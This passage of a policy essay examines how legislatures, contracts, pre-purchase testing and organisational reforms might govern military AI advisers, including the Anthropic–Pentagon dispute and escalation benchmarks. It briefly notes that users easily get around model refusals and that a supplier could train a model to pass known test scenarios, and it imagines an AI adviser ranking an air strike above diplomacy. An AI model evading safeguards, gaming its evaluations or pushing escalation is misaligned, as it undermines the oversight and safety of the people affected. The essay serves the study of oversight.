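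The Senate's rules were not yet law in early December 2026. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final act. After the Democrats won the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that negotiators expected to release the final package within days. It was not yet clear whether the package included the rules on military AI.

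### Other countries

Britain has relied on guidance. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) consider Britain's 2024 framework a better foundation than the American directive because it proposes certification, outside audits and a list of decisions that nobody may delegate to a machine. But the framework is not binding regulation, and it does not settle how to test a system that keeps changing.

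Germany's main statute on military deployments has no comparable rule for AI, but one could be added. Since 2005 the statute has required the government to obtain parliament's consent before sending armed forces on operations abroad. The request must describe the mission, its legal basis, the number of troops and the planned duration. A legislature with this power could also require the government to disclose whether an AI system had contributed to the threat assessment, and what other evidence supported the assessment. The weakness is the exception for emergencies, which lets the government act first and ask for consent afterwards. Ministers would use this exception if they were warned of an imminent attack.

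### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can act without waiting for a legislature. It can forbid certain uses in its contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, or stop the service when it learns of a breach.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, and its model Claude ran on secure government servers. In February 2026 it emerged that the military had used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A dispute followed over how far Anthropic could restrict the Pentagon's use of the model.

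Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its model Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human oversight. It also argued that AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, which surveillance law did not anticipate. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It denied wanting to use Claude in either way Anthropic had ruled out, and objected to a private company having a say in military operations.

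Both sides had a reasonable point. A company knows the weaknesses of its own product, and engineers do not normally certify a machine for a task they think it will fail. But voters cannot remove a company's directors, and few people would want a supplier to be able to switch off a system during a battle. The Pentagon's position was also somewhat odd, because it denied intending to do what the limit would have ruled out. Accepting the limit would therefore have changed little for it, and it objected mainly to the precedent.

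The Pentagon ended the contract and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also have driven away other customers. In March a federal judge blocked the label, which looked like an attempt to punish the company. The ruling limited what the government could do to a supplier that disagreed with it, but did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

Other suppliers were more accommodating. OpenAI reached an agreement as Anthropic's talks were failing. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes, and restrict using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Such a clause mostly repeats public regulation, so it adds little. Court filings later showed that a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, had run inside the Maven targeting system during the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley,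 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited the system with supporting strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

### Whether a contract can replace a law

The limits that AI companies set for themselves have often not lasted. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, while still forbidding the use of its models to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google removed a 2018 commitment not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Neither company needed anyone's permission, and both later cited national security and competition with China. Erskine and Miller point out that these arguments also help the companies lobby against regulation. A promise is of limited use if a company can withdraw it when a large contract becomes available, even if the company sincerely believes that democracies need a lead in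 AI.

A supplier may also be unable to tell whether a customer has broken the contract. A ministry that runs a model on a closed network need not let the supplier see what it asks. Training the model to refuse certain requests offers some protection, because it will still refuse them on a closed network. But users can easily get around these refusals, as Touchent did with his board game.

A supplier can restrict only its own product. Anthropic's refusal changed which company's model the Pentagon used, but there is no sign that it changed what the Pentagon was willing to do. A statute applies to every supplier, so a cautious company does not lose business to a less cautious one.

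Contract terms are still useful where no law exists. The dispute made public a disagreement about military AI that would otherwise have stayed in confidential negotiations, and members of Congress introduced several bills within months. But a contract cannot replace public regulation, because the government is both the customer and the body that would be accountable for a breach, and the people most at risk, such as those living near a foreign missile base, are not parties to the contract.

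### Testing before purchase and after each update

A military buyer can demand evidence about an AI system before signing a contract. Section 1533 of the US defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to form a team to assess AI models. The team must produce a standard assessment method by June 2027, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

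Basumallik and colleagues think this is a sensible start but doubt that it can keep up, because companies release new models many times a year. Congress also set no minimum performance, so a weak method could satisfy the law. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to revise its purchasing procedures so that it could adopt the newest models rapidly. The Pentagon's January AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment between a system's behaviour and its users' intentions. Officials who must both follow the law and adopt models quickly will probably put speed first unless Congress keeps asking about the tests.

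The assessment of a strategy-selecting system should test how readily the system recommends escalation. Such a test has no answer key, because experts disagree about the right response to most crises. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking every question several times, shuffling the options, changing which country the model advises, and checking whether the options leave out something the model would otherwise propose. They also recommend separate tests for related subjects. In their benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation, but none differed significantly on whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. A buyer who tested only the second subject would have missed the differences on escalation.

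A ministry could base contract conditions on these methods. It could require the system to give the same recommendation in at least four of five identical runs. That would be demanding, because the models in the benchmark did so on only about 67 per cent of the escalation questions. The ministry could also require that the advice stay the same when the options are reordered, and that every answer include at least one course of action without force.

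Such conditions would catch a system that was unstable or considered too few options, but not one that was consistently wrong. A supplier that knew the test scenarios could train its model to pass, so the testers would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly. The testers should not work for the supplier or for the office that has already announced the purchase.

Testing also has to continue after purchase. Suppose a contractor updates a system every month, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of making its advice noticeably more aggressive. The chance of at least one such change in a year is about 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). Directive 3000.09 calls for a new review after a substantial change to a weapon's software, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise it for not defining "substantial" or stating how often to re-examine a system that keeps learning. The size of a change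 is a bad guide to its importance, since experiments have shown that one sentence about the language a model reasons in can transform its nuclear advice.

A practical rule would be to run a short set of escalation questions after any change to the model, its standing instructions or its data sources, and the full set if the answers have changed. The ministry would keep the previous version ready to restore. These steps take time and computing power, and a contractor that must fix a security flaw overnight will ask for an exception.

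### Rules that AI researchers help to write

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include neuroscientists with expertise in AI and an officer-scholar from the US Army War College, believe that defence officials have written military AI policy with too little technical help. They would apply extra oversight to any system that relies on modern machine learning and contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice about lethal force, even if a human supervises it. Under this definition, a ministry could not avoid scrutiny by calling its system "decision support". One of their examples is the version of Llama that Scale AI adapted for military planners.

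They make five proposals:

- Governments should ban AI systems from making nuclear launch decisions, whatever the human oversight, and either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or restrict it tightly.
- A voluntary group of states should develop standards for testing military AI and keep revising them. Each government would test its systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal its secrets.
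- Governments should ban "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers.
- States should clarify when civilian models, data centres and researchers that contribute to military systems become lawful targets in war.
- Universities and companies should publish their own rules for keeping civilian research separate from military work, and disclose their military funding.

The proposal on nuclear advice goes well beyond the Senate draft and is the only one that would restrict what reaches a president before a launch decision. The proposal on standards is the most practical, because people who have seen civilian software fail are more likely to know where to look for the same failures in a military system. One common failure is *brittleness*, a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from those in training or testing. For example, a targeting model tuned and tested only in temperate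 Europe may fail in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical images.

The case for AI researchers is weaker when the subject is war itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would rank real-world performance above the ability to explain a model's decisions. This makes sense for a system that recognises tanks, because testers can repeat the task thousands of times. A system that advises on whether to go to war has almost no real-world performance to measure, and a government that acts on its advice has to explain itself to other states. Test panels for such systems would need diplomats, historians and lawyers as well as engineers.

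The researchers also have a stake in the matter. Much of their article concerns the danger that military demand will restrict publication, travel and international cooperation in AI. This worry is legitimate, but the proposal to separate civilian from military research does more to protect universities than to prevent a bad decision about war.

### Changing how governments decide

Several contributors to Erskine and Miller's collection propose changing the organisations that use AI systems. Osoba proposes his minimum governance standard to manage the complexity of organisations in which people and AI make decisions together. Such a standard might require each system to have a named official, a written statement of purpose, and conditions under which staff must stop using it. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could check all three. The obvious risk is that officials would fill in the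 forms and change nothing else.

Logan's proposal to borrow the rules of evidence from international criminal law applies after a war has begun. A legislature could strengthen it by telling courts and inquiries to assume that any missing logs would have hurt the government's case. Ministers would then gain little by switching off the logging. But this rule would deter only leaders who expect to face an inquiry, and a leader who is winning a war may not expect one.

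Yee-Kuang Heng fears that automation bias will combine with the ordinary failings of committees, such as *groupthink*, the tendency of a close group to suppress its doubts. His remedies, as Erskine and Miller summarise them, are to train decision-makers, reorganise the settings they work in and challenge groupthink. For example, a security council could ask each member for a written judgement before anyone sees the machine's recommendation. The council could then compare these judgements with the machine's output, and a junior official who had already written that they saw an exercise, not an attack, might find it easier to say so.

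The act for 2026 orders the Pentagon to promote *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments in which staff can practise using AI tools without affecting real operations. Basumallik and colleagues praise Congress for including people with little technical skill. A minister who has watched a system give contradictory advice on the same invented crisis will probably trust it less in a real one. However, it is difficult to get ministers to attend such training and to remember it two years later.

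In another article in the collection, Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that as AI systems spread through a government, it may become worse at learning from its mistakes and less responsive to criticism from other states. If they are right, one training course would not be enough, because the government would gradually lose the habits the course was supposed to teach.

The final article, by Mitja Sienknecht, deals with decisions that nobody can attribute to a person or a machine. She proposes *proxy responsibility*, under which designated people agree in advance to answer for such decisions. An advisory AI oversight body would set up the arrangement. The benefit is mostly preventive, since an official who knows she will answer for a system has a strong reason to demand tests and refuse a rushed update. But the arrangement could make a junior official the scapegoat for a minister's decisions,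 and a leader in a hurry can ignore a body that only advises.

### The prime minister's adviser under each measure

In the test case, a prime minister bombed a neighbour's missile sites on the advice of an adapted commercial language model. Suppose her country had adopted all these measures.

A nuclear law like the American one would have had no effect, because the strike was conventional. Rules like those in the Senate draft would have bound the defence ministry but probably not her civilian office. If the ministry had run the adviser, the incident reports might have included an exercise in which the adviser recommended a similar strike and officers dismissed the idea as reckless. That would have been a valuable warning if somebody had passed it on to her staff. A German-style law would have required her to seek parliament's consent, though in an emergency she could have done so after the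 strike.

Anthropic's limits would not have covered the case either, because the adviser was not spying on citizens and a human ordered the attack. A supplier could write a clause against advice on starting wars, but it could not know what she had asked on a closed government network.

Testing would have had a better chance. Suppose the adviser ranked the strike first 60 per cent of the time in crises like this one. If testers had run the same crisis five times, the top recommendation would have varied in about 91 per cent of such tests, showing the buyer that it depended partly on chance. Testers who let the adviser answer freely might also have noticed that it ranked a telephone call to the neighbour's president below an air strike. If the contractor had connected a new intelligence feed the week before, the retest might have shown that the advice had become more aggressive.

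But a law modelled on Section 1533 might never have required those tests. Section 1533 defines a major AI system as one with at least 500 users a year, and a prime minister's AI crisis adviser might have only 20. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this threshold could exclude some of the most powerful systems in the most consequential roles. A threshold based on what a system can influence would be far more sensible. The definition that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose would probably include the adviser, since it gave advice about lethal force. Their proposed ban on AI generals would not cover the adviser, because the ban concerns orders to soldiers.

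Under Osoba's standard, a named official would have had to approve the adviser's use in decisions to attack, and might have restricted it to summarising intelligence. Heng's changes would have applied that night. If the cabinet had written down its own judgements first, somebody might have asked why nobody had called the neighbour's president. Sienknecht's designated official would have had a personal reason to ask the same question. Logan's rules would have applied only at the inquiry.

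Most of these measures would therefore have taken effect months before the crisis or after the strike. Only the organisational ones could have influenced the discussion while the prime minister was still deciding. Those are the hardest for an outsider to enforce, because a court can establish whether a ministry ran a test more easily than whether ministers listened to the one colleague who disagreed.

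### The fear of falling behind

Opponents of these limits argue that adopting them alone gives a country's rivals an advantage. A foreign army that skips the tests gets the newest model earlier, and one that lets machines return fire may win the first exchange. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that this fear discourages governments from regulating by themselves, and the companies that abandoned their military restrictions have used a similar argument.

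The objection is strongest for automated self-defence, where a unilateral rule, like a treaty, would need an exception for incoming missiles. It is much weaker for decisions about whether to start a war. A cabinet can usually spend an hour considering alternatives without losing its chance to attack. If a forecast leaves only minutes to decide, that is a reason to distrust a plan that depends on the forecast being right.

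How much is lost by delaying a new system for testing also depends on how reliable new systems are. Suppose a tested AI adviser judges 80 per cent of crises correctly, and a new version would judge 84 per cent correctly, or only 40 per cent if it has a hidden flaw. The untested version is better on average only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 9 per cent. A ministry that installs it immediately is betting that its supplier has kept the risk below that level, for a possible gain of four percentage points during the few months that testing would take.

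Keeping logs, naming a responsible official and banning machines from launching nuclear weapons would not slow down an air defence battery. Other measures could put a state at a disadvantage. A state that refused to let AI help choose nuclear targets might plan less efficiently than a rival that allowed it, and a state that published its test results could show an enemy where its systems fail. It could instead share the results only with a parliamentary committee, as governments already do with other intelligence, but the public would then have to trust the committee.
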